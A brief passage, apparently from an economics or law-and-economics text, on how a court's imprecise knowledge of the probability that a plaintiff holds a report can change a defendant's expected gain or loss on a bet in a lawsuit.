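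In all four models, the designer knows the probabilities exactly. A court would rarely know how often a given kind of report exists when damage is high, and small errors can matter. When damage is high, the defendant in the lawsuit loses half a cent on average on his bet, because the plaintiff then has the report 1 per cent of the time. If the true figure were half a per cent, he would gain about a quarter of a cent on average by betting against an honest plaintiff.
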